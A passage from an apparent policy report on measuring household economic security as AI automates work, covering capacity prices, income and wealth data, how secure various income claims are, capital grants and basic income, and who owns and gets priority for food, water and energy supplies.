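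PJM's prices have become less informative because state governors and federal regulators agreed to a cap. The July 2026 price was at the cap, and without it the auction would have cost $29.7 billion, according to PJM estimates reported by Utility Dive. The cap protects households from the full increase but also hides it from anyone watching only the price, as price controls did in Calcutta in 1943. The shortage is still visible in the amount of capacity PJM bought, which was 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires, after a shortfall of 6,517 megawatts in the previous auction. PJM says this means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

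In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from the costs of their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and he proposes separate auctions in which data centres would pay for their own capacity. If PJM adopts his proposal, household bills could stop rising with AI demand even if data centres keep growing, so the number of data centres is a poor measure of what households pay.

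There is much less evidence of an effect on water bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in a day. Generating their electricity used roughly twelve times as much water. A dry town with several large sites could still have a serious problem, so the water indicator has to be local. Pressure on land is also mainly local and arises where data centre operators can outbid housebuilders for particular sites.

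### How soon the figures appear

| Figure | Period it covers | Date of publication | Time after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total household income and consumer prices | October 2026 | 25 November 2026 | 25 days |
| Estimated income of each fifth | 2025 | 16 June 2026 | 5½ months |
| Median and 10th-percentile income | 2025 | 15 September 2026 | 8½ months |
| Detailed income, taxes and benefits of each fifth | 2022 | January 2026 | About 3 years |

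Price data are published quickly and revised little. In November, RTTNews' *U.S. PCE Price Index Rises 0.3% In October, In Line With Estimates* (2026) put September's annual inflation at 3.7 per cent after a slight upward revision. PJM's capacity price gives even earlier warning, because the July 2026 auction set a charge that customers will start paying in June 2028, leaving almost two years to prepare help with bills.

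Figures for total income are also published quickly, but a single month's figure means little. The first estimate of income growth in September 2026 was 0.2 per cent, which was revised to 0.3 a month later. Libnanews' *United States* reports that disposable income rose by 0.5 per cent after inflation in October, partly because of one-off payments related to Medicare. Families that didn't receive those payments may have done much worse that month.

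Data on income by group are slow to arrive. When the Census Bureau published its record median income for 2025 in September 2026, prices had been rising faster than average wages for five months, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figures also mostly predate large cuts to food and medical benefits.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its estimates for each income fifth sooner by using machine learning to relate past income distributions to current national totals. This should work well while those relationships hold. But if AI removed a kind of job that had always grown with the economy, the model would have no earlier example to learn from, and its estimates could be least accurate in the year people most needed them. Payroll and benefit records, which arrive within weeks, would be a useful check.

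### Countries where few people live on wages

The International Labour Organization estimates that more than half of the world's workers are in informal employment, without the legal protection of a regular job. Many have no fixed hourly wage, and governments often learn about their incomes from surveys taken several years apart. Where informal work is common, the household income share is therefore partly a guess, and small changes in it are weak evidence that the true share has changed.

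Measured income can also mislead when families grow their own food, because national accountants count that food as income, usually at the local price. If the price of maize doubles, so does the measured income of a farmer who eats her whole harvest, although she has no more food than before. Counting the hours of work needed to buy a basket of necessities would be just as misleading for her, because a higher shop price for maize doesn't hurt her until her harvest fails, as it did for families in Lower Shabelle in 2011.

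Ratios can still work if analysts match them to how each group lives. For herders, analysts already use the livestock-to-grain ratio. For a street seller, the useful ratio is how much food a day's takings buy after she has paid for her stock. For a farmer, analysts need to compare the harvest with what her family eats, then add what any surplus would sell for. For a household without a tap, the main burden of getting water may be time, so the basket should include the hours spent fetching it.

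AI could affect these households in ways that local wage data would not show. A son in the city might lose his call-centre job and stop sending money home, or higher energy prices might make fertiliser more expensive. Regular surveys of meals, water and money from relatives would probably show both effects sooner than national income statistics.

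## Owned assets and discretionary transfers as sources of household income

A dollar of dividends and a dollar of food stamps count equally in the coverage ratio because they buy the same amount of food, but they differ in how easily someone else can take them away. If AI replaces wages, most people will live on a mix of property income and payments from governments, companies or relatives. A warning system would then need to record both the amount of a household's income and the kind of claim the household has to it.

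### How easily others can end a claim

| Claim | Who can end it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owned property, such as savings, shares or a home | A legislature, or a creditor if the property secures a debt | Pass a law or win a court case, usually with compensation |
| Contractual pension | The employer or insurer | Become insolvent, or renegotiate the contract |
| Constitutional benefit | A large majority of legislators, often with the voters | Amend the constitution |
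| Statutory benefit | A legislature | Pass an ordinary law |
| Annually appropriated payment | A legislature, or a governor or president with a veto | Approve less money, or approve none |
| Corporate gift | The company's managers | Stop paying |

This order is a rule of thumb for countries whose governments obey their courts. Everything from the statutory benefit down is a discretionary transfer, because an ordinary decision can end it. People who have paid into a scheme often assume they have a stronger claim. Ephram Nestor paid American social security taxes for 19 years, and the government stopped his old-age pension after deporting him. In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions gave him no property right to the pension.

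A contract protects pensioners only while the other party can pay. After Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, most of its retired workers outside the police and fire services lost 4.5 per cent of their monthly pensions and all future cost-of-living increases, although Michigan's constitution forbids cuts to public pensions. Money from relatives has no legal protection, though many families are more dependable than a company.

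### Two measures and an example

Two numbers describe how exposed a household is. The first, $O$, is the share of its necessities that owned claims could pay for. The second, $M$, is the number of months that its savings would last if transfers stopped:

$$O = \frac{A}{E}, \qquad M = \frac{S}{E - A - W}$$

$E$ is the monthly cost of necessities, $A$ is monthly income from owned claims, $W$ is monthly wages, and $S$ is the savings the household can spend immediately. If $A$ and $W$ together cover $E$, the household can pay for necessities indefinitely without drawing on $S$.

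Suppose that a household without wages needs $2,000 a month for necessities. It gets $500 from assets and $1,500 from a transfer, and it has $6,000 in savings. Its coverage ratio is 1.0, but income from its assets covers only 25 per cent of its necessities. If the transfer stops, the household has to draw $1,500 a month from its savings, which will last four months. If the government halves the transfer instead, the savings last eight months. If the price of necessities rises by a tenth just as the transfer stops, the savings last about three and a half months.

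$M$ is also the time available for everyone else to respond. A relief programme that takes four months to set up would reach this household just as its money ran out, and would come too late for most of its poorer neighbours.

To live entirely on owned claims, the household would need $24,000 a year from property, which requires assets of $600,000 at a return of 4 per cent. At the same rate, the $500 a month it already receives implies assets of about $150,000. If it could sell those assets gradually, they and the savings would last about seven and a half years, so $M$ understates the position of anyone with property that is easy to sell. But each sale would reduce the household's later income from property.

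A home should be treated separately because it provides shelter instead of cash. If this household owned a flat it would otherwise rent for $800 a month, the flat would cover 40 per cent of its necessities, less repairs and property tax. The flat would not provide food, and the household would have to pay rent if it sold the flat.

### What American households own

The median American family's net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) was $215,900 in 2025. This figure comes from the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers about 4,300 families every three years, as reported in AFRAM News' *Black Family Wealth Falls 25% as Racial Gap Widens, Fed Finds*. At an annual return of 4 per cent, that wealth would bring in $720 a month, or 36 per cent of the necessities in the example. This overstates the income a typical family could draw, because much of its wealth is the home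 it lives in. The median homeowner had a net worth of $458,900, while the median family that did not own a home had $10,600, an amount that would bring in $35 a month at the same return.

Mean net worth was about $1.06 million in the 2022 survey, so dividing American wealth equally would have given every family more than the $600,000 it needs in the example. Forcing a division on that scale would probably lower asset prices, but the figure still shows that the shortage comes from how wealth is distributed.

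Between 2022 and 2025, the poorest US families came to have less to fall back on even as their incomes appeared to improve. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports modest income gains at the lower ends of the income and wealth distributions. Over the same period, the median net worth of the poorest quarter by wealth fell by 56 per cent to $1,700, AFRAM News reports. That would buy less than a month of necessities even if it were all cash. The share of families behind on loan payments rose from about 12 per cent to nearly 20. The survey interviews a different sample each time, so it cannot show which families used up their savings, and nothing in it links the fall in net worth to AI.

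The best source on savings that people could use immediately is the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), a separate survey from October 2025. Respondents gave the largest emergency expense they could meet at once from savings alone. Thirty per cent of adults could not manage $500, and 18 per cent could not manage $100. The share unable to meet $500 was 32 per cent on an older version of the question, which half the sample answered, and Barr (2026) gave 31 per cent in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. Only 38 per cent of adults could meet an expense of $5,000 or more, so the invented household, with $6,000, is better prepared than most.

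Fifty-five per cent of respondents said they had set aside enough for three months of expenses, but only 50 per cent could meet a $2,000 expense at once. The Federal Reserve suggests the gap arises because some people counted retirement accounts, which they would use after losing a job but not for an ordinary emergency. Another 15 per cent said they could cover three months by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30 per cent could not cover three months at all.

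The people whom automation might affect first have particularly little saved. In the American payroll study of AI-exposed occupations, the workers whose employment had fallen were young, and only 37 per cent of adults under 30 had a three-month fund, compared with 71 per cent of those aged 60 or over. Many young adults can rely on their parents, since about half of those under 30 live with a parent. Counting only their own savings therefore makes $M$ too low, but their parents could lose their jobs too.

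### Why the two wealth datasets differ

In the November 2026 speech, Barr put the bottom half's share of American wealth at about 2 per cent. Four months earlier, Barr had said it was less than 3 per cent. The figures are compatible but come from different Federal Reserve datasets, the first from the Survey of Consumer Finances and the second from the quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts.

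Batty, Briggs and colleagues (2019), in *The Distributional Financial Accounts*, explain how the Federal Reserve builds the quarterly figures. Statisticians first adjust the survey's definition of wealth to match the one used in the national balance sheet. They add estimates of items the survey doesn't fully measure, such as life insurance and defined-benefit pensions, which pay a set amount for life. They then estimate values for the quarters between surveys. Finally, they calculate each group's share of every type of asset and debt and apply those shares to the national totals.

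The last step can change a group's share of wealth even if the survey correctly measures the group's portion of each asset. Suppose the survey finds housing worth 100 and company shares worth 100, and the bottom half owns 10 of the housing and 1 of the company shares. It then has 11 out of 200, or 5.5 per cent. If the national accounts put company shares at 200, the bottom half's 1 per cent of them is worth 2, so it has 12 out of 300, or 4 per cent.

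Counting pensions makes more sense when measuring wealth than when measuring security. A worker cannot sell a pension promise to pay the rent, and the promise is less secure than owned property because it depends on the employer's solvency. Analysts need each type of claim listed separately to calculate $O$.

Quarterly publication also makes the accounts look more current than they are. *Distributional Financial Accounts models updated for the 2023Q3 release* (Federal Reserve, 2023) explains that every quarter after the latest survey is an extrapolation. The figures Barr used in July 2026 came from a June release, before the Federal Reserve (2026) published the 2025 survey on 9 October. The recent quarters therefore relied on a distribution from 2022, updated with national totals and other data. If AI changed who owned what, such a model could miss it until the next survey.

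Wealth shares, like average income, barely change when the poor lose what little they have. The median loss in the poorest quarter was about $2,200. If all of those roughly 33 million households lost that amount, the total would be less than a tenth of one per cent of American household wealth. The number of households with less than a month of savings would be a far better warning, and the October survey could provide it. That survey's results took seven months to publish, which is quick for such a survey but longer than most poor households could live on their savings.

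### Alaska's dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. A statute contains a formula for the amount. In June 2016, after a collapse in oil prices had caused a large state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature had approved for the dividend. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050, so a family of four lost about $4,100. The fund held more than $50 billion at the time.

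State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to pay the full amount without an annual vote. In Wielechowski v. State (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The court found that the constitution protects the fund's principal, but that the dividend needs a new appropriation from the legislature each year, like other state programmes, and that the governor can veto it.

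Alaska's dividend is legally an annual appropriation, which puts it near the bottom of the table, although many Alaskans think of it as their share of a fund they own. Since 2016 it has varied between $992 and $3,284, depending mainly on what the legislature and governor agreed. In 2025 it was $1,000, although the fund had grown to more than $80 billion. Anyone designing a public fund to replace wages would need to consider the law governing its payments as carefully as its size.

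### American food stamps in November 2025

About 42 million people were receiving food stamps (SNAP) when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025. Everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to the benefit, but Congress has to provide the money each year, and it had failed to pass a budget. The Department of Agriculture had enough money for October. On 10 October it told the states to hold back their payment files for November, and later that month it announced that no benefits would go out on 1 November.

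A contingency fund held roughly half of what a month's benefits cost, but the department said it could not legally use the fund. On 31 October, two federal judges disagreed. The government then planned partial payments. One of the judges ordered full payments, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. Some states had already paid in full by then, while families elsewhere got part of their benefit or nothing. Full payments resumed after the shutdown ended on 12 November.

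The benefit stopped because Congress did not act, although no one had repealed it or changed who qualified. Social security pensions went out as usual that month because a standing law authorises the spending without a yearly vote. Whether a payment needs fresh approval may therefore predict an interruption better than whether the law describes it as a right. Social security has a different weakness. Its trustees projected in 2025 that the old-age fund would run short in 2033 and could then pay only 77 per cent of benefits. AI could bring that date forward by reducing the payroll taxes that finance the fund, but the trustees would still publish a warning years in advance.

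The Federal Reserve finished its October survey four days before the food benefits were due. About four in ten adults with incomes below $50,000 could not cover a $100 expense from savings. Among those with family incomes below $25,000, 21 per cent said their household sometimes or often did not have enough to eat in the previous month. For many of these families $M$ was a matter of days, so even a two-week delay could mean missed meals.

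### Argentina's pension accounts

From 1994, private companies held the compulsory pension contributions of millions of Argentine workers in individual accounts. On 21 October 2008, during the global financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed abolishing the system. The Senate gave final approval on 20 November, and the state took over assets worth between $25 billion and $30 billion.

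The government argued that the companies charged high fees and that falling markets were destroying people's savings. Its critics said that it needed the money to pay its debts, and both claims could be true. The law promised account holders state pensions at least as good as their existing benefits, but they now had a statutory benefit in place of property, and later governments could change it and inflation could erode it. Some people had also made voluntary contributions, and in the Deprati case of 2016, more than seven years after the transfer, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a saver who wanted his back.

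The case shows that a government can also revoke claims that people own, and can do so quickly. Savers had a month's notice, hardly more than SNAP recipients had. The accounts were unusually easy to take because ten companies held the savings of about nine million people, and more than half of the money was already in Argentine government debt. Seizing nine million homes or vegetable plots would be much harder. A ranking of how secure assets are should therefore consider how concentrated their custody is and whether their value depends on the same government that pays the benefits.

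Property still had advantages over discretionary transfers. American food benefits stopped without a vote, but taking property required a proposal, a debate and votes in both houses of Congress, and the owners got something in return.

### Giving people capital

If machines earn what workers used to earn, people who own a share of the machines can keep an income. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds this into an economic model. Each household receives its wage plus a return $R$ on every dollar of wealth:

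$$R = r + \theta\,\frac{\Pi}{K}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary return on capital, $\Pi$ is the extra profit from automation, $K$ is the economy's capital and $\theta$ is the fraction of that profit going to domestic households. A low-skilled household with savings is partly protected, because its property income can rise when its wage falls.

A household's protection is proportional to the assets it already owns. Suppose $r$ is 4 per cent and the automation profit is 5 per cent of capital. If $\theta$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $R$ rises from 5 to 8 per cent. A household with $150,000 in assets gets $12,000 a year instead of $7,500, while one with $1,700 gets $136 instead of $85. Keeping AI profits with domestic owners does little for people without assets unless somebody also gives them some.

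In the first of Bayraktar's two scenarios, automation displaces many low-skilled tasks, makes retraining harder and makes old equipment obsolete, and its profits go to a few owners. People then consume less than they would have without automation. In the second, productivity gains are stronger, less equipment becomes obsolete, ownership is broader, and consumption rises. Because the scenarios differ in several ways, comparing them doesn't show how much ownership alone contributes. Bayraktar describes the first scenario as a stress test and uses rough proxies to place the present American economy near the boundary between the two.

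The United States has begun a small version of capital distribution. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account called a Trump Account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Parents and others can add more. At a return of 4 per cent after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,030 in 18 years, roughly one month's necessities in the earlier example. To have $600,000 by age 18, a child would need about $296,000 at birth. Connecticut's "baby bonds" program invests $3,200 for each child born into a qualifying low-income family, which is more generous and better targeted but still provides far too little income to live on.

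Several of the larger proposals come from people who run AI companies. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and the same rate on privately held land. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. He estimated that each might receive $13,500 a year within a decade, so a couple could cover necessities of $2,000 a month. Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy options included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. AI companies would pay the taxes themselves, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but such proposals also make rapid automation easier to defend.

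The legal form of Altman's fund would matter as much as its size. The legislature could change next year's tax and distribution, as Alaska's can with its dividend, but people would own the shares they had already received. Britain's Child Trust Fund, a modest example of this difference, gave children born from September 2002 an account with at least £250 from the government. A new government ended the payments for children born after the start of January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them.

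### Guaranteeing people an income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Its main advantage over capital is that it can support a household quickly. The household in the example would need another $450,000 of assets to live on property alone, but a basic income of $1,500 a month could fill the same gap starting next month. A government can also raise the payment when rents rise, and recipients don't have to know anything about investing.

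Paying $1,500 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would be expensive but not impossible. It would cost about $4.8 trillion a year, or some 15 per cent of GDP, before any savings on other benefits. A public fund earning a 4 per cent return would need about $120 trillion to cover that, well over half of everything American households own. A much richer economy could more easily afford either the payments or the fund, but it could start the payments decades before it finished building the fund.

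One worry about regular cash payments is that recipients would stop working. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced work by 1 to 1.5 hours a week. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) studied Alaska's dividend and found no fall in overall employment but more part-time work. The worry would also matter much less if AI removed the jobs, since people would no longer be giving up work that anyone wanted them to do.

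The same American experiment suggests that a guaranteed income would not by itself build household wealth. Recipients spent more on housing, food and cars, and their savings rose a little, but so did their debts, and their net worth did not improve. Spending the money this way is sensible for families who lack necessities, but it would leave many of them with little to fall back on if the payments stopped. Governments might cut the payments once they depended less on the recipients' work and taxes.

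A constitutional right to the payment would move it up the table, though a court cannot easily force a bankrupt or hostile government to pay. Companies can also strengthen their promises by contract. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a "windfall clause" that would bind an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This would be more reliable than a voluntary gift, provided that somebody had the legal standing and the money to sue.

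### Selling, dilution and falling returns

Poor households may sell their capital soon after they receive it. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for cash, often for 20 dollars or less, during an inflation that had wiped out their savings. A family that needs food this week has good reason to sell a share that may pay a dividend in five years. But the sellers missed out on later increases in the companies' value.

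A ban on sales can prevent this. When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it gave them shares in new corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. It later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Such a ban protects $O$, the share of necessities covered by property, but adds nothing to $M$, the months that a household could survive, because the shares can't be sold in an emergency. A household with valuable shares could still be unable to pay for food while it waited for the next dividend. Allowing people to spend the dividends but not the capital, and giving them some cash savings, would solve most of the problem.

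Dilution can shrink a holding even if nobody sells. Suppose a company worth $10,000 has 100 shares and a public fund owns 10 of them. The company issues another 100 shares to outside investors at $50 each, half their real value. The company is now worth $15,000, so each share falls from $100 to $75 and the fund loses a quarter of its money. If the investors had paid the full $100, the fund would have lost no money, but its voting power would still have halved. Rules against issuing underpriced shares help prevent the financial loss, but they don't help if the profits of automation go to new companies in which the fund has no stake. To share in those profits, the fund would have to keep buying into new companies.

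Returns may also fall when people most need them. At 2 per cent instead of 4, assets of $600,000 bring in $1,000 a month, half the cost of necessities in the example. American shares lost more than a third of their value in 2008, just as unemployment began to climb steeply. Automation might be different, because machines that reduce wages should also raise profits, which would make shares in AI companies good insurance against losing a job. But competition could pass the gains to customers instead, and owners of older businesses might lose along with their workers. If automation made a call centre obsolete, a family that worked there and owned a share of it would lose both incomes. In Bayraktar's bad scenario, the yearly rate at which capital wears out or becomes obsolete rises from 6 per cent to about 18 per cent.

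## Who owns food, water and energy supplies, and who is served first in a shortage

A household that owns shares in a company receives income from them, but usually has no right to what the company supplies. A family that owns part of a waterworks still has to buy its water, and in a drought it gets only as much as the rules allow.

### Four separate rights

*Legal title* is ownership of the thing itself, such as a silo or a pipe. The *right to income* is a claim on the money it earns. *Voting control* is the power to appoint the people who run it, and *priority of use* is the right to be served before others in a shortage. A farmer who owns her field outright may hold all four rights, but different parties often hold them for large supplies.

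Farmers and local cooperatives elect the board of CHS, an American grain cooperative. Investors who bought its preferred shares on Nasdaq receive fixed dividends but have almost no votes. A farmer who stores wheat in a CHS silo can still own the wheat. The wheat goes to whoever has a contract for it, perhaps a flour mill in Asia, and people who live next to the silo have no special claim to it.

Thames Water owns the mains and treatment works that serve about 10 million people in and around London, but it needs licences from a government agency to take river water. In 2024 the pension funds and foreign state funds that controlled the company refused to invest more. Its survival then depended on its lenders, whom it owed almost £20 billion and who receive interest before shareholders receive any dividend. In a drought the company can ban hosepipe use, but it needs ministers' approval to restrict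 businesses. English law also lets it refuse a new industrial connection that would endanger supplies to homes.

White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes Goodnight Wind, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in Texas. One company owns the wind farm, and another, Ensign Infrastructure, is responsible for a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside it. Developers plan to build the data centre in partnership with Google, and it will normally use the wind power first. In a grid emergency, the state's Public Utility Commission requires the data centre to disconnect within 30 minutes, without payment, so that the wind farm's whole output can go to the grid. This condition binds any later owner, so a sale would not change who is served first in an emergency.

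### Tracing a company to its human owners

A beneficial owner is a living person who ultimately owns or controls a company. To find that person's share of the profits, analysts multiply the ownership percentages along each chain of companies, then add the results. Cross-holdings, in which companies own parts of each other, make this harder because the chain loops back on itself.

Suppose a holding company owns most of a grain mill, and the mill owns part of the holding company:

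| Company | Anna | Ben | Small shareholders | The other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 35% | 0% | 45% | 20% |
| Mill | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Let $h$ be Anna's ultimate share of the holding company and $m$ her ultimate share of the mill. Then

$$h = 0.35 + 0.20m, \qquad m = 0.60h$$

which gives $h = 0.40$ and $m = 0.24$. By the same method, Ben has a claim to 45 per cent of the mill's profits and the small shareholders to 31 per cent. Multiplying along the direct chain alone would give Anna 21 per cent and miss the money that goes round the loop.

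Anna may nevertheless run the mill. The holding company has a majority of the mill's votes, so it can choose the mill's managers, who vote the mill's 20 per cent stake in the holding company. If they side with Anna, she has 55 per cent of the holding company's votes. Many countries forbid a subsidiary to vote its parent's shares for this reason. Under such a ban, Anna would have 35 of the 80 votes that count, which is probably still enough if the small shareholders rarely vote. So Ben, who has the largest claim to the mill's profits, may have no say in where its flour goes.

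### The network of corporate control

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, were the first to map this kind of control across the world's multinational companies. They started with 43,060 multinationals in a 2007 database and followed every recorded shareholding up and down, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders with a million links between them. They defined the control that shareholder $i$ has through the network as

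$$c_i = \sum_j C_{ij}v_j + \sum_j C_{ij}c_j$$

where $v_j$ is the revenue of company $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of control that $i$ has over $j$, and $c_j$ is the control that $j$ has over other companies in turn.

Nobody can observe $C_{ij}$, so Vitali and colleagues estimated it using three methods. The first makes control equal to the percentage of shares. The second gives a majority owner full control and everyone else none. The third compares the squares of the shareholdings, so a modest stake carries a lot of control when all the others are tiny. Under the third method, Anna would have about 75 per cent of the control over the holding company.

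Cross-holdings inflate the results because the formula counts the same revenue again each time it goes around a loop of ownership. In an example with six companies and total revenue of 6, the formula gives one company control over 54. Vitali and colleagues cut this to 3.7 by removing the loops that return to that company, and made a further correction for outside shareholders with small stakes in a loop.

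"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders, 0.61 per cent of the total, held 80 per cent of the control over multinationals' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated, with 4.35 per cent of companies and shareholders accounting for 80 per cent of it. A group of 147 multinationals, three-quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40 per cent of the control and, through shares in one another, almost complete control over their own group. The results were similar under all three rules for estimating control from shareholdings.

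Vitali and colleagues had no evidence that this group had ever acted together. When the study appeared, the complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam objected that ownership doesn't always bring control, since fund managers hold many shares but may not try to direct the companies. The agreement between the three rules doesn't answer this objection, because all of them infer control from shares. In 2017 Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were together the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies, but that they usually voted with management. The list also dates from 2007, and the names have changed since then. Lehman Brothers, ranked 34th, collapsed in 2008.

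The study's method is more useful than its findings for understanding who owns essential supplies. The study weights companies by revenue, so a dollar of perfume sales counts as much as a dollar of bread sales. It also starts from multinationals, so it can miss a town's waterworks.

### Concentration at each stage

The best evidence for food, water and energy is a set of separate figures, because no comparable map exists. In the table, the seed estimate comes from the campaign groups ETC Group and GRAIN (2025), the land figure from Lowder and colleagues (2021), the potash figure from US Geological Survey data and the retail figure from Australia's competition regulator (2025).

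| Supply | Stage | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Seed | Four companies sell about 56% of the world's commercial seed |
| Food | Fertiliser | Canada, Russia and Belarus mine about two-thirds of potash |
| Food | Land | The largest 1% of farms work more than 70% of farmland |
| Food | Grain trade | Four traders handle perhaps 70–90% of world trade |
| Food | Retail | Two chains make 67% of Australian supermarket sales |
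| Water | Rights | One irrigation district holds about 70% of California's basic share of the Colorado River |
| Water | Treatment and mains | Usually one supplier in each place |
| Energy | Fuel | Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium |
| Energy | Generation | One state company produces about three-quarters of French electricity |
| Energy | Grid | Usually one operator in each place |

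The grain trade figure is the weakest. It has been in circulation for more than a decade, and in that time China's state trader has grown and two of the largest companies have merged. Cargill is privately owned and doesn't publish the data needed to check it. The land figure shows who farms the land, which is often not who owns it, because many large farms rent.

High market concentration is also more dangerous at some stages of supply than at others. If one seed company stops selling, farmers can often buy from another or plant saved seed for a season, but a household cannot switch to another water main. Most people already depend on a local monopoly for water and for the wires that carry their electricity. In rich countries this has rarely left them without either, because regulators and voters constrain the monopolist. Concentration figures are therefore more useful for identifying where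 a failure would do the most harm than for predicting whether one will happen.

### Losing human owners

An indicator of ownership concentration cannot detect a shift from human owners to companies that ultimately belong to nobody, because ownership could shift this way without becoming more concentrated. If ten people owned every grain silo in a country, ownership would be extremely concentrated, but the owners would still need to eat, a government could tax them, and their heirs might run the silos differently. If ownerless companies held the silos instead, no human owner would have the right to change what the companies did with the grain. Concentrated human ownership calls for taxes and competition law, while ownerless companies call for rules about who may own and direct a company.

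The network equations of Vitali and colleagues have no solution if a group of companies wholly owns itself, because the ownership chains never reach an outsider. They report no such group in their data, although the companies at the core of the network held about three-quarters of one another's ownership. Analysts could use the same method to calculate the percentage of each essential supply whose ownership chains end with living people, or with governments that answer to them. A sustained fall in that percentage would signal a loss of human ownership. Charitable foundations already have no owners and do little harm, so analysts would need to investigate a low value before treating it as a danger.

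AI systems cannot currently own food, water or energy supplies, because no major legal system treats software as a person that can hold property. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI legal personhood or related status, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* describes an Ohio bill that would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, and would void any appointment of an AI system as a director.

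Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that people could get round such rules by setting up a limited liability company, binding it by contract to follow a program's decisions and then resigning as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

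AI can gain influence over a company without legally owning it. Human directors can approve whatever a system recommends, and the company's legal ownership would not change.

### Ownership registers

Registers of beneficial owners, which governments created to fight money laundering, are the obvious source for tracing who owns essential supplies. They have recently become less useful for this in the United States and the European Union.

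The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that American companies and citizens would no longer have to report beneficial owners to its financial crimes agency, and that the agency would delete what US persons had already filed. The rule took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed abroad and registered in the United States must still report, and they may leave out American owners. The Treasury presented the change as relief for millions of small businesses. The register was never open to the public, so the change affects outside researchers less than it affects investigators.

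In the EU, a 2022 court ruling ended the public's right to search beneficial ownership registers. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a "legitimate interest". According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, the directive presumes this interest for journalists, campaigners and academics whose work concerns money laundering. A researcher who wants to know who owns a region's flour mills might not qualify. Before the new rules, Malta and Cyprus had turned away journalists and campaigners who sought access to their registers, Transparency International reported in *Legitimate interest 2.0*. Member states had to provide the new access by July 2025 and adopt further rules on the registers by July 2026, according to eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*. The directive's general deadline is July 2027, but a single access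 point for real estate information isn't due until July 2029.

Even a complete register could miss some owners. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) sets out the EU's ownership test, which applies to stakes of 25 per cent or more. Anna's 24 per cent of the mill falls just below that threshold, though a separate test of control should identify her. Five people with 20 per cent each might not appear. When a company can identify no beneficial owner, EU rules require it to name its senior managers, so the register would still list people for an ownerless company.

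A narrower survey might work better. On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The audit will cover each project's owners and controlling interests, expected water use and power source. A government could request the same information from every large grain trader, waterworks and power station.

### Electricity contracts and the Texas law

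AI companies increasingly sign electricity contracts that last decades. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years once its owner restarts it. A contract like this mainly determines who pays for the plant and at what price. The electricity still flows through the shared grid, so the contract alone wouldn't keep Microsoft's data centres running in a blackout. But a data centre built beside a power station and connected behind its meter takes electricity before the grid does, unless a regulator orders otherwise.

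Texas has rules for this because its grid nearly collapsed in February 2021. During a winter storm, operators cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power. Connecting 5,000 megawatts of data centres to a grid without adding generation would turn a 20,000-megawatt shortage into a 25,000-megawatt one. Other customers would lose 5,000 megawatts more than before if the data centres stayed on, but would be no worse off if the data centres were cut off first.

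The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) makes the second outcome possible in three ways:

- **Compulsory cut-offs.** Utilities must be able to cut off any new customer connected directly to high-voltage lines when they impose blackouts. This covers customers connected after 2025, whatever their size, except critical industrial sites and gas facilities.
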